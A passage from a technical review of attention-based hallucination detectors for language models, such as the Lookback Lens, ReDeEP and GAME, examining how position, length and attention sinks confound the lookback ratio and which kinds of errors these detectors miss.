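Their measurements only partly support this. They compared correct and hallucinated answers to questions asked without a passage. In Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, most heads gave the current token more weight when the answer was hallucinated. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, most heads gave it less weight, though the difference was less significant, and attention was more spread out in hallucinated answers. The current token is part of the answer, so more weight on it tends to lower the lookback ratio. If the same differences occur in answers based on passages, a low ratio may be a warning sign in some model families and a weaker or even misleading one in others.

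### A large attention weight can have little influence

Attention weights are also a risky guide to influence, because a head multiplies them by value vectors that differ in size. Suppose a head puts 0.7 of its attention on context tokens whose value vectors have length 0.1, and 0.3 on one answer token whose value vector has length 1. The context adds a vector of length at most 0.07 to the head's output and the answer token adds one of length 0.3, so the answer token has over four times as much influence with less than half as much attention. This can happen when much of the weight on the context goes to an attention sink.

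Xu and colleagues' results show how misleading attention can be in practice. They calculated two properties of the hallucinated and good translations, once from attention weights and once from relevance propagation. One was the share of source tokens with a high contribution. The other was how static the contributions were, meaning how little they changed from step to step. The table gives the average difference between hallucinated and good translations, in standard deviations, for hallucinations that were fluent rather than repetitive:

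| Property | From attention weights | From relevance propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of source tokens with a high contribution | +0.51 | −1.13 |
| How static the contributions were | −1.10 | +2.16 |

According to relevance propagation, fluent hallucinations drew on fewer source tokens and kept drawing on the same ones. Attention weights suggested that they drew on more source tokens and returned to the same ones less. For repetitive hallucinations, the two methods gave consistent results.

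We can't infer from a low ratio that the passage had little influence on the token. This is a bigger problem for the explanation than for the detector, because a logistic regression needs only some regular relation between the ratios and the labels, and it can give a head any coefficient that fits.

### A low ratio may be a symptom

Supported text can have low ratios too. Once the model has written "The Ellerby foot", it can complete the word with little help from the passage. The model can also write a supported date from stored knowledge instead of taking it from the passage. Voita and colleagues found that the source's influence declines over the course of an ordinary translation, so some decline is normal.

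When the ratio does differ for an unsupported claim, the error may have caused the difference. Suppose the model has written "and cost" and a copying head searches the context for a price. The passage contains none, so nothing there matches well. Because the attention weights have to sum to 1, more of the weight goes to other tokens, perhaps in the answer. In that case, the model's mistake was to start a clause about the cost. The ratio is low because the passage gives no price, and more attention to the passage would not have produced one.

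A contradiction such as "opened in 1947" is different because the passage contains the right date. More attention to that date might prevent the error, unless the model is already attending to it and still gets it wrong.

Low attention to the passage can help detect unsupported claims even if it doesn't cause them, as long as the two reliably occur together. Whether it causes them matters for preventing errors and for predicting whether the detector will keep working. If it doesn't, a model trained to attend more to the passage could keep making unsupported claims that the detector no longer catches.

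### ReDeEP's two scores

Sun and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to find the cause. Their detector, ReDeEP, separately scores how much a response uses the passage and how much it uses parametric knowledge. They studied Llama-2-7B-Chat on the training set of RAGTruth.

They calculate the external context score separately for each head. At each generated token, they take the 10% of passage tokens to which the head gives the most weight and average those tokens' vectors from the model's last layer. The score is the cosine similarity between this average and the last-layer vector of the current token:

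$$E = \frac{\mathbf{e} \cdot \mathbf{x}}{\|\mathbf{e}\|\,\|\mathbf{x}\|}$$

Here **e** is the average of the selected passage tokens' vectors and **x** is the current token's vector. A score near 1 means the two vectors point in almost the same direction. A response's score is the average of the scores of all its tokens.

The parametric knowledge score measures how much each feed-forward layer changes the model's prediction. Sun and colleagues convert the vectors before and after the layer into probabilities for the next token, as if each were the model's final output. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is zero if they are identical and grows as they differ more.

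Sun and colleagues found that the average external context score was higher for truthful responses than for hallucinated ones in 1,006 of the 1,024 heads. Parametric knowledge scores were higher for hallucinated responses, especially in the later layers. The heads whose context scores were most closely related to hallucination also tended to be copying heads, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.46 depending on how the relation was measured.

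The external context score doesn't measure how much attention the passage gets, so the figure of 1,006 heads is weaker support for the Lookback Lens than it may seem. The score uses the top 10% of passage tokens whether the head puts 90% of its attention on the passage or 1%, so two heads with very different lookback ratios could have the same score.

The score also depends on the meaning of the generated text. An invented price isn't similar to anything in a passage about an opening date and a ferry, so its score will probably be low wherever the head attends. This may be why almost every head shows the difference, including heads that aren't involved in copying. Repeating the calculation with randomly chosen passage tokens would show how much the attention contributes.

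The parametric knowledge score is also indirect, because a feed-forward layer can change a prediction without adding a stored fact. Sun and colleagues found that these layers changed predictions less in truthful responses that the model could have produced without the documents than in hallucinated ones. A high score may therefore reflect a guess rather than a stored fact.

The two scores overlap considerably as detectors. On RAGTruth responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat, the context score alone had an AUROC of 72.3, the parametric score alone had 69.5, and the combination had 73.3. Another version, which compares chunks of text instead of tokens, reached 74.6. It uses a separate embedding model to measure how similar the most strongly attended passage chunk is to the response.

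Wang (2025) argues in *SEReDeEP* that token-level scores can mistake rewording for hallucination, because two answers with the same meaning can have very different internal vectors. *SEReDeEP* replaces both of ReDeEP's scores with estimates of semantic entropy, which is uncertainty about an answer's meaning rather than its wording, and reports accuracy gains of 3% to 10%. This fits the suspicion that ReDeEP's context score depends heavily on what the model wrote as well as on where its attention went.

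### Did the model look in the right place?

A low external context score could mean that a head attended to the wrong part of the passage, or that it attended to the right part but the model failed to use it. In an appendix, Sun and colleagues tried to distinguish these two explanations. They took responses in which Llama-2-7B-Chat had hallucinated, divided each passage into chunks, and found the chunk with the highest average attention while the model was writing the unsupported words. They then asked GPT-4o whether this chunk could be evidence of a conflict with the response. The answer was yes in 77.5% of cases.

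Sun and colleagues concluded that the model more often loses information its attention heads have retrieved than fails to retrieve it. They suggest that copy-suppression heads, which reduce the probability of a token that other heads are copying, may be responsible. If they are right, most of these errors happen while attention is on the relevant text, and the simplest version of the argument for lookback ratios is wrong.

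The 77.5% figure is hard to interpret. One chunk always has the highest attention, even if the passage as a whole gets very little. A model that put 0.02 of its attention on the passage, most of it on the right sentence, would pass the test, although its lookback ratio could be very low. The figure also needs a baseline, because a random choice would often be right in a short passage with three chunks, and the share might be just as high when the model writes supported text.

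For additions, it isn't clear where the model should attend. The footbridge passage doesn't give the price, so attention to any of its sentences could count as correct or as a failure. GPT-4o also saw an explanation of the error before it judged the chunk, which may have made it more likely to find a connection. The experiment shows that models can attend to relevant text and still get it wrong, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

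### Disturbing the heads and layers

Correlations can't show whether attention causes the errors, so Sun and colleagues also intervened on the model. They replaced the attention scores of the 32 strongest copying heads with random noise and, for comparison, disturbed neighbouring heads in the same layers. In a separate test, they multiplied by ten the output of the five feed-forward layers most closely related to hallucination, using adjacent layers as the comparison. Both interventions lowered the probabilities the model assigned to the text of truthful responses more than the matched controls did.

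These components matter for producing supported text. But Sun and colleagues measured the probability that the disturbed model assigned to existing truthful responses and did not have it write new ones. A lower probability could mean that the model would have invented something, chosen different words for the same fact, or produced nonsense.

The noise also doesn't simulate attention leaving the passage. It gives context and answer tokens the same weight on average, so it moves each head's lookback ratio to about 0.5. This raises the ratio for heads that normally favour answer tokens. The damage probably comes from heads no longer attending to the right tokens, which the lookback ratio doesn't measure.

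Sun and colleagues also used their findings to change what the model writes. When a token's ReDeEP score crosses a threshold, their method, AARF, amplifies the output of the copying heads and weakens that of the chosen feed-forward layers. For Llama-2 on RAGTruth, it multiplies the heads' output by 5 and the layers' output by 0.2. GPT-4o judged the resulting answers more truthful overall than the ordinary ones. This is better causal evidence because it concerns new text, and it fits the idea that the model retrieves information and then loses it. But AARF changes both components at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the heads. It also amplifies what those heads pass on without redirecting their attention.

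### Choosing better continuations

Chuang and colleagues tested guided decoding on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The model generates eight candidate chunks at a time, and the Lookback Lens, a classifier they had trained on CNN/DM summaries, picks the best one. On 1,000 XSum articles, guided decoding raised the share of summaries that GPT-4o judged correct from 49.0% to 58.6%. On Natural Questions, it raised the share of responses containing an accepted answer from 71.2% to 74.2%.

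Having eight candidates to choose from doesn't by itself explain the gain on XSum. When classifiers trained on hidden states chose among the candidates, between 47.5% and 48.9% of the summaries were correct, no better than without guidance. The candidates for each chunk also follow the same passage and the same answer so far, so their scores can't differ because of the passage's length or how far the answer has progressed. The ratios must therefore carry some information about whether the passage supports a candidate, beyond the effects of those two factors.

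Guided decoding doesn't change the model's attention, so discarding candidates with low ratios would improve the summaries even if low ratios accompanied unsupported claims without causing them. In the same procedure, an entailment model raised the score on XSum to 59.0% by comparing the texts, without using Llama-2's attention weights. Chuang and colleagues point out that their method can't correct an error if none of the eight candidates is right. They suggest changing the attention directly as a faster alternative.

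### Editing the attention weights

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Gradient-guided Attention Map Editing*. Their method, GAME, has the model write a chunk of eight tokens and scores it with a classifier trained on lookback ratios. If the score is too low, GAME changes the attention and has the model write the chunk again. It adds a bias to the raw scores before the softmax:

$$a = \text{softmax}(s + \eta\, \Delta\, b)$$

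The bias *b* favours the context, and η sets the strength of the edit. For each head, the direction Δ is 1 if a higher lookback ratio would raise the classifier's score, −1 if it would lower the score, and 0 if it would make little difference. For a logistic regression, Δ is the sign of the head's coefficient. GAME therefore pushes attention towards the context in heads where Δ is 1 and away from it in heads where Δ is −1.

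The table shows the percentage of correct summaries or answers from Llama-2-7B:

| Method | XSum | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 49.0 | 71.2 |
| Guided decoding | 58.6 | 74.2 |
| GAME | 59.0 | 73.2 |
| GAME, all heads pushed towards the context | 53.9 | 71.7 |

GAME does about as well as guided decoding in about a seventh of the time. It also comes closest to testing whether attention causes unsupported claims, because it changes the attention and then checks the text. But when no rewritten chunk passes the threshold, GAME keeps the highest-scoring one, so part of its gain may come from selection. Making edits in random directions and then applying the same selection would show how much of the gain comes from selection.

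The results give only modest support to the idea that more attention to the passage prevents errors. Pushing every head towards the context, the most direct test, gained 4.9 points on summaries but only 0.5 on questions. The larger gains came from treating heads differently, which included pushing some of them away from the context. With strong edits (η above 2), the model wrote nonsense.

The shape of the bias raises another doubt. In the main version, the bias for the *i*th token is 1/*i*, which is largest at the start of the prompt. With η set to 1 and a positive direction, the edit multiplies the first token's weight by 2.7, the tenth's by 1.1 and the hundredth's by 1.01, before the softmax rescales the weights to sum to 1. Most of a long passage gets almost no boost, and the first token, which is often an attention sink, gets by far the most. Wang and colleagues also tried a bias that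 treats all context tokens equally. With η set to 1, it would shift attention substantially towards the context, raising a head's lookback ratio from 0.07 to 0.17. That version scored 54.3 on XSum, compared with 59.0 for the main version, which mostly changes the first few tokens.

GAME's results on another model, Phi-3-mini, are also hard to explain by better attention to the passage. Wang and colleagues used the same classifier for Phi-3-mini and Llama-2-7B. It fits both because each has 32 layers of 32 heads, but heads at the same position in different models generally don't share a role. GAME would therefore have pushed many of Phi-3-mini's heads in more or less arbitrary directions, yet the model's score still rose from 50.4 to 52.3 on XSum and from 69.0 to 72.0 on Natural Questions. Gains this small could be due to chance or to selecting the highest-scoring chunks.

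## What else moves the ratio: length, position and attention sinks

Even when the model relies on the passage as much as before, a head's lookback ratio can change with the context length, how much of the answer the model has already written, and the presence of tokens that draw attention without contributing much content. If any of these tends to accompany unsupported claims, a classifier can use it as a shortcut. The detector will then score well in testing but fail on texts where the shortcut no longer works.

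### Unsupported claims tend to come late

In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had four models summarize documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They split each summary into small factual claims, used an entailment model to score how well the document supported each claim, and averaged the scores within each fifth of the summary. For long summaries of 8,000-token Wikipedia articles, Llama-3.1-8B's averages from first to last were 0.76, 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.61. Mistral-7B was an exception, as its average for 3,000-token articles rose from 0.73 in the first part to 0.83 in the last.

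Human-written summaries of news articles dipped in the middle and recovered towards the end, so the drop isn't simply a feature of summaries. Yang and colleagues also found that Llama gave the last sentence of its summary nearly four times as much attention as the first or middle one, while Mistral gave all three about the same. They concluded that more attention to generated text goes with more hallucination. But position, attention and errors all change together in Llama's summaries, so a classifier that only detected the end of a summary would seem to confirm the same link.

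These figures also suggest a limit on how much position can explain. If Llama's average for each fifth of a summary were the share of claims there that were supported, a detector that used only which fifth a claim came from would have an AUROC of about 0.56. The Lookback Lens scored 0.66 on windows from a new task, so position could account for roughly a third of its improvement over chance. This comparison is rough at best because the models and texts were different.

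Late text may be risky because the model has run out of supported things to say. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, found evidence for this in vision-language models, which write text about an image. They cropped each image to about a third of its area, or described part of it in the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes left the model with less to describe, and it began to mention nonexistent objects earlier. A text model might do the same if a user asks for a long answer about a short passage. A detector that had learned to flag late text would then miss these early errors.

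### How position and length get into the ratios

The Lookback Lens has no feature for position, but its ratios carry information about position because some heads' ratios rise as the answer grows while others stay level. A logistic regression can use these differences to cancel the effect of position or to treat position as evidence of whether a claim is supported, depending on which fits the training labels better.

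Matys and colleagues added a position feature to their classifier, the passage's share of all the tokens so far, to offset the decline in attention mass on the passage. For a 300-token passage in a 400-token context, this share is 71% after 20 generated tokens and 50% after 200. A head that spreads its attention evenly puts exactly these shares on the passage, so the classifier can subtract the expected decline.

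The added feature also indicates a token's position in the answer. It falls with every new token, so the classifier could use it to mark late text as suspicious regardless of where the heads attend. Matys and colleagues don't compare results with and without the feature, so we can't tell how the classifier used it or whether it helped.

Context length can also mislead a classifier, because a longer context lowers a head's ratio even when the head divides its attention in the same way. *FaithBench* (2024) found that some models hallucinate more on short passages, often by adding information, but that the pattern varies between models. If a model makes most of its errors on short passages, a classifier would learn to treat the high ratios that short contexts produce as a sign of hallucination, whereas for a model with the opposite pattern it would treat them as a sign that the answer is supported.

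### What length can do alone

Longer responses are much more likely to contain an error somewhere. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that one model's hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of its responses to 85% in the longest fifth, on a dataset that appears to be RAGTruth.

This rise can occur even if late sentences are no worse than early ones. If every sentence had an independent 10% chance of being unsupported, 27% of three-sentence responses and 85% of eighteen-sentence responses would contain at least one unsupported sentence. A detector that judges whole responses is therefore more likely to use length as a shortcut than one that judges eight-token windows.

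*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared response length with established detectors on questions asked without a passage. The table shows AUROC averaged over three question sets. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies among several sampled answers, and Eigenscore measures how consistent the model's internal representations of those answers are.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
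|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |

For Mistral, the length of a single answer detected hallucinations as well as Eigenscore did, and Eigenscore had a 0.89 correlation with length. The study counted refusals as hallucinations, which may partly explain this, because a refusal is often longer than a short factual answer. The study didn't test the Lookback Lens.

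Response length helps detect hallucinations only when responses vary in length. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, a classifier that used only response length had an AUROC of 0.843, and adding more features, including the model's confidence, raised it only to 0.858. On targeted questions with uniformly short answers, length had an AUROC of 0.449, slightly worse than chance.

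Some detectors measure more than length. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* found no consistent dependence on length among the detectors it studied. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) sorted outputs into four groups by length and tested its own detector, which reads a model's internal state, separately on each group. The AUROC stayed between 0.955 and 0.980, so the detector does more than separate long outputs from short ones. The test didn't check whether position within an output affects the detector's scores.

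### A position-only baseline for attention detectors

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether attention-based detectors depend on position. They studied image captions that mention objects missing from the image. One of their detectors, SVAR, sums a token's attention to the image, and another, PAS, sums its attention to the caption so far. These sums closely resemble the two quantities in the lookback ratio, but neither is averaged over tokens. They compared the detectors with a baseline that used only each object's position in the caption.

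Across six models, the average AUROC was 81.3 for SVAR, 81.2 for PAS and 79.7 for position alone. Dividing the position by the caption's final length raised the position-only average to 80.5, but a detector running while the model writes couldn't know that length.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the detectors use position, since a similar score doesn't prove that they do. In one test, they removed the sentences before an object, which moved it earlier. In another, they replaced those sentences with uninformative text, which left its position almost unchanged. Both detectors scored the object as less suspicious after the removal. By comparing the two tests on LLaVA-1.5-13B, they attributed 93% of the change in SVAR's score and 98% of the change in PAS's score to position.

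The two detectors also worked nearly as well when Chen and colleagues replaced the image with a blank grey one and kept the original caption and labels. When they prompted LLaVA to start with the smallest and least obvious objects, it made its errors earlier and both detectors fell close to chance.

The result varies by model. For Qwen3-VL, SVAR scored 79.3 and position alone scored 73.9, so attention apparently carried some information that position didn't.

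Position probably explains less of the Lookback Lens's performance. The ratio partly adjusts for answer length, and errors in text seem less concentrated at the end than errors in captions, though this rests on a rough figure of 0.56. Measuring how much less position explains would require running the same baseline on the Lookback Lens's own data.

### Short errors and long supported stretches

Another problem with the scores of around 90 on predefined spans is that the supported and unsupported spans also differ in length. An unsupported span is a marked phrase, perhaps two or three words long, while a supported span can be a whole response.

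The difference in length helps a logistic regression only if something else shifts the average. Averages over short spans vary more than averages over long ones. If single-token ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.10, averages over 4 tokens have a standard deviation of 0.05, and averages over 64 tokens have one of about 0.01. But if both groups have the same mean and a symmetric spread, a short span's average is above a long span's as often as below it, and AUROC stays at 0.5.

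A token's position in the response can shift the lookback ratio. Suppose a head always puts 0.6 of its attention on a 400-token context and the rest on the answer so far. Its ratio averages 0.15 over an error-free 100-token response, leaving out the first token, and 0.25 over a four-token error around the 90th token of another response. The classifier could separate these two spans even though the head divides its attention the same way in both.

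The kind of word being written can also shift the ratio, because heads may well behave differently when the model is writing a number, whether or not the number is supported. Marked phrases are often names, numbers and other specific details, while long supported stretches also contain many words like "the" and "and". In the answer about the Ellerby footbridge, the fair comparison for "£2 million" is "1974", but the predefined span averages "1974" with the six other tokens of "The footbridge opened in 1974 and cost".

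Chuang and colleagues' 13B classifier scored about 30 points lower on windows, which all have the same length, than on spans. Some of that gap must come from windows that mix supported and unsupported text. However, the Lookback Lens also scored only about 71 in Frasca and colleagues' test on single tokens, which can't be mixed. Single tokens are noisier than averages, so this result doesn't measure the bias in the spans, but it is a reason to distrust the scores near 90.

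### How the first token can imitate grounding

An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention although it carries little meaning. It is often the special marker at the start of the prompt. A head's attention weights have to sum to 1 even when no token is relevant, and a sink can absorb the weight that isn't needed elsewhere. The sink's value vector is often small, so this attention has little effect on the head's output.

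The lookback ratio counts this attention as attention to the context. Suppose 200 generated tokens follow a context of 400, and a head puts 0.55 of its attention on the first token, 0.05 on the rest of the context and 0.40 on the answer. The ratio is about 0.43, exactly what it would be if the whole 0.60 were on the passage. Without the first token, it is about 0.06. The table shows some other ways to divide the attention:

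| First token | Rest of context | Answer so far | Ratio | Ratio without first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The ratio rises from the first row to the second, although the head's attention to the passage does not increase. Attention to the rest of the context triples from the first row to the third, but the ratio stays the same.

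A sink's weight can change with what the head is doing, which makes the ratio less reliable. A constant weight would do little harm, because the ratio would still respond when attention moved between the passage and the answer. But a copying head might put 0.60 on the passage as the model writes "1974", and the same 0.60 on the first token when the model invents a price and there is nothing to copy. Its ratio would be 0.43 both times, so the classifier could not use it to distinguish the supported date from the invented price.

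If the idle head put even more weight on the first token, its ratio would be higher for the invented price than for the date. The classifier would then give the head a negative coefficient, even though it attends to the passage exactly when it should. This could explain some of the negative heads in the Lookback Lens.

### Sinks in the answer

Sinks can also form in the text the model has written. Suppose that, in the table's first row, 0.20 of the attention moves from the first token to a full stop in the answer. Total attention to the context falls from 0.60 to 0.40 and the ratio falls from 0.43 to 0.25, although attention to the context after the first token stays at 0.05.

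Binkowski and colleagues argue that the Lookback Lens mainly detects this second kind of sink. In their account, sinks in the answer make the model refer back to its own text, which lowers the ratio in its original form and is associated with hallucination. Sinks in the prompt raise the ratio without showing that the model is using the passage, so a high ratio isn't a reliable sign of support.

They support this partly by locating the sinks. They gave each token a sink score, the average attention it receives from later tokens, and ranked the tokens within each head. In Llama-3.2-3B, the top-ranked token was almost always in the prompt, and the second usually was too. From the third rank down, tokens were increasingly often in the answer, especially for maths problems. The strongest sinks were mostly special markers, spaces, punctuation and formatting.

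This makes their account plausible, but Binkowski and colleagues didn't test the ratio itself by recomputing the Lookback Lens without the sinks. That test would show how much of the detector's signal depends on the sinks.

The researchers who built SinkProbe also argue that a sink matters more when its value vector is large. SinkProbe uses only attention weights, but its most informative layers were often those where heads had larger outputs for hallucinated answers. This match was clearest in the middle layers and didn't hold in some others. The researchers describe sink scores as a correlational signal and caution that the match doesn't show that sinks cause errors. To test that, they suggest interfering with sinks, for example by switching off heads.

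### The ratio still works without a passage

Some of Binkowski and colleagues' results suggest more directly that the ratio measures something besides grounding. They trained the Lookback Lens to separate right from wrong answers to TriviaQA questions, and its AUROC was between 0.811 and 0.868 for the four models. The context held only the question and the prompt's other text, so these scores can't reflect support from a passage.

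Answer length explains at most part of this. On the same question set, *The Illusion of Progress* found an AUROC of 0.640 for the length of Llama-3.1-8B's answers. The Lookback Lens had 0.868 for that model, though the two studies used different prompts and labels. The ratio may reflect how heads retrieve stored facts, which may differ when the model knows the answer.

The ratio may still measure support when there is a passage, but the trivia results mean that a good AUROC doesn't prove that it does, even after accounting for length and position.

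### Controls that could separate the explanations

Most of these shortcuts are easy to test for, but few of the tests have been run on the Lookback Lens.

| Possible shortcut | Control | Where it has been run |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the answer | Predict errors from position alone | Chen and colleagues, on image captions |
| Length of the response | Score outputs of similar length separately | *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, on another detector |
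| Length and wording of spans | Match each error with a supported phrase of the same length, position and kind | No reported test |
| First-token sink | Leave out the first token and retrain | No reported test |
| Attention to instructions and question | Count only the passage | Matys and colleagues, with sums instead of ratios |

The position baseline would be a logistic regression given only the number of tokens before each window and the length of the context. If it scored close to 66 on windows from a new task, the Lookback Lens's result there would be weak evidence that it measures grounding. A score close to 50 would largely rule out position as the explanation. Chuang and colleagues' published ratios and labels should make this easy to check.

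Their guided decoding controls for position and context length, but the candidate chunks can still differ in wording and in whether they contain a sink such as a full stop.

Matching phrases would need more care, because an unsupported number should be compared with a supported number at a similar point in another response. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) treats the first token of a hallucinated span separately from those that follow, on the hypothesis that some tokens are easier to detect than others. An error's first token should therefore also be compared with the first token of a supported phrase.

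Counting only the passage would also exclude the start marker, which comes before it, but not sinks inside the passage, such as punctuation. Multiplying each attention weight by the length of its value vector before averaging would reduce the influence of any sink with a short value vector, wherever it is. In the table's first row, this would lower the ratio from 0.43 to 0.07 if the first token's value vector were 2% as long as the others.

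Chen and colleagues' blank-image test could be adapted to text. Researchers could keep the answers and labels, replace each passage with an unrelated one of the same length, and recompute the ratios by feeding the model the new passage and its original answer. A detector that depends on the passage should do much worse. If a detector's AUROC hardly changed, it would have to be relying on something in the answer or the question, such as position or wording.

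## Errors it misses and sound text it flags

Even without any of these shortcuts, a lookback ratio would only measure how much attention the context gets. A detector built on it should therefore miss errors that a model makes while attending to the right part of the passage, and flag sound text that the model writes while attending mostly to its own earlier words. Chuang and colleagues don't report scores by kind of error, and Ogasa and Arase report them only for their own detector and a fine-tuned language model. The evidence for particular cases therefore comes from other detectors or from models that describe images, or is only inferred from how the ratio works.

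### RAGTruth's four kinds of error

Niu and colleagues divide contradictions and additions, which they call "conflict" and "baseless information", into evident and subtle ones. An evident contradiction is a plain factual error, such as a wrong name or number. A subtle one swaps in a term with different implications. An evident addition is an invented detail, while a subtle one extends the passage with an inference, a sentiment or a common assumption. These examples come from their appendix:

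| Kind | Source | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Evident contradiction | Most of the 500 injured people reached Kathmandu by road | The team airlifted 500 injured people |
| Subtle contradiction | The law covers "disparaging" trademarks | The law covers "disqualified" trademarks |
| Evident addition | The restaurant offers takeout | It offers takeout and delivery |
| Subtle addition | The happy hour is "amazing" | The happy hour runs daily from 4 to 7 pm |

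The line between evident and subtle is unclear, since invented opening hours seem at least as concrete as an invented delivery service. Two annotators labelled each response and agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of spans.

The annotators also overlooked some errors. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares the original labels with a revised set, which marks errors in 676 responses that the annotators had passed as clean. In one, the source gives a total of 100 sick people (95 passengers and 5 crew), but the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". About a quarter of the 3,540 spans added in the revised set were errors of number or logic like this one. If a detector caught the overlooked errors, they would count as false alarms under the original labels.

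### Contradictions are usually harder to detect

Ogasa and Arase's detector uses attention within the output, such as how much attention a token gets from later tokens. The table compares it with their fine-tuned Llama model and shows the percentage of unsupported tokens that each found, for evident errors only:

| Task | Evident contradictions, share of unsupported tokens | Contradictions: attention | Contradictions: fine-tuned | Additions: attention | Additions: fine-tuned |
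|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 8% | 4.0 | 7.8 | 74.4 | 63.8 |
| Summaries | 33% | 16.4 | 18.6 | 46.5 | 43.7 |
| Data-to-text | 49% | 64.7 | 43.7 | 50.5 | 51.6 |

On questions and summaries, both detectors missed most contradictions. The fine-tuned model has access to the words of both texts, so the difficulty isn't specific to detectors that use attention. The detectors may miss contradictions partly because they are rare, since recall on them rises with their share of the errors. Data-to-text contradictions may also be simpler, since many concern a yes-or-no field, such as whether a restaurant takes reservations.

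Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, found the same gap with a different method. They hide each word of the output and use a small text encoder to look for a match in the source. A word with no good match counts as unsupported. On questions and summaries together, the method found 75.8% of evident additions and 82.9% of subtle ones, but only 15.8% of evident contradictions and 18.3% of subtle ones.

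Contradictions may be hard to catch because the source contains closely related text. In one case, an association opposed certain laws and the output said that it had "urged" them. The encoder matched "urged" to the source with a confidence of 0.787, above the cutoff of 0.68, so the error passed. It caught a wrong number, "twenty" for a range of four to fifteen, because the confidence was only 0.471. A lookback ratio plausibly has the same weakness, because the attention heads can attend to related text in the passage whether or not the model reports it correctly.

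An entailment model also struggled with contradictions, although such models should be well suited to them. In *Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion* (2026), the model compared outputs with the source and had an AUROC of 0.806 on subtle additions and 0.666 on evident contradictions. Two other detectors reached about 0.73 on those contradictions, including SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with others sampled from the same model.

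This weakness may barely lower a detector's overall score. Suppose 8% of unsupported tokens are contradictions and the rest are additions. If a detector has an AUROC of 72 on additions and 50 (chance) on contradictions, its overall AUROC is 0.92 × 72 + 0.08 × 50, or about 70.

### Errors made while attending to the passage

The Lookback Lens is likely to miss unsupported claims in four kinds of cases. In every row except the second, the passage is "The Ellerby footbridge opened in 1974. It replaced a ferry." In the second row, the search has instead returned "The Ellerby road bridge opened in 1931." The correct label is "unsupported" in every row.

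| Case | Output | Expected attention | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread detail | The footbridge opened in 1947. | High on the right sentence | Measured on other detectors |
| Irrelevant document | The footbridge opened in 1931. | High on the wrong document | Mechanism only |
| False join | The footbridge replaced a ferry that opened in 1974. | High on both sentences | Mechanism only |
| Open question | The footbridge is 60 metres long. | Uncertain | Mechanism only |

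**Misread details.** Ogasa and Arase give a real example from a news summary. The article said that US national parks would waive their fees on Saturday and Sunday as part of National Park Week, which ran from April 18 through April 26. The summary gave the free days as April 18–19 and 25–26, so the model apparently took one weekend to mean both weekends of that week. It almost certainly used the article's dates to produce these, so some heads presumably attended to the right sentence. Ogasa and Arase's detector flagged the incorrect dates, but their fine-tuned model did not. They don't report whether the Lookback Lens did.

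A model can also copy the wrong phrase exactly. *HaluNet* (2025) describes a model that was asked in what state companies ship oxygen in bulk. The answer in the passage was "as a liquid", but the model gave a nearby phrase about 20 °C and atmospheric pressure. Copying from the passage should produce high ratios in the copying heads, so a lookback detector would probably pass this answer. HaluNet, which uses token probabilities and hidden states, gave it a risk score of 0.909, so other internal measurements can reveal this kind of error.

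These cases may be exceptions to a general tendency. *InterpDetect* (2025) calculated external context scores like ReDeEP's and found that, for every attention head, higher scores were associated with fewer hallucinations. But that result combines all kinds of error, and the score depends on what the model wrote as well as its attention.

**Irrelevant documents.** Chuang and colleagues studied only cases in which the input contains the correct facts. *LUMINA* (2025), which introduces another detector based on context use, similarly assumes that a model should rely on the retrieved text if that text contains enough information. When the search returns the wrong document, the model can attend heavily to it and still make an error. For example, it might take the date 1931 from a document about a road bridge and give it as the opening date of the bridge the user asked about. The statement "The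 road bridge opened in 1931" would be supported, although it wouldn't answer the question. The two outputs differ only in the name of the bridge, so their ratios for "1931" could be nearly identical.

**False joins.** In the footbridge example, all the facts come from the passage, but the sentence connects them wrongly. Niu and colleagues give a real case of this error. According to the source, a couple divorced in 1968, and the woman met the surviving members of her ex-husband's band at a premiere in 2006. In the output, the couple "later reconciled and attended" the premiere. Most of the sentence is supported names and dates, so even if the ratios fell at "later reconciled", an eight-token window would dilute the drop.

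Of the four cases, the outcome is least certain when the passage doesn't give a length. Copying heads then have nothing to copy, so their ratios may fall and the detector may catch the invented figure. The ratios may also stay high, because heads can attend to "footbridge" in the context to retrieve a stored fact, or put their spare attention on the first token. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) studied this kind of error using SQuAD 2.0, a dataset that includes questions its passages can't answer. It found that classifiers could detect hallucinations from hidden states, but it did not test lookback ratios.

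A detector might flag a correct refusal because its lookback ratio is low. Niu and colleagues told models to reply "Unable to answer based on given passages" when the information was missing. A model can copy that sentence from the instructions, which gives a high ratio if the whole prompt counts as context but could give one close to zero if only the passage counts.

### How much attention an image gets, and what it contains

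Models that describe images provide the most direct evidence that we can't determine whether a claim is supported from the amount of attention. For these models, the image serves as the passage, and mentioning an object that isn't in it counts as an unsupported claim.

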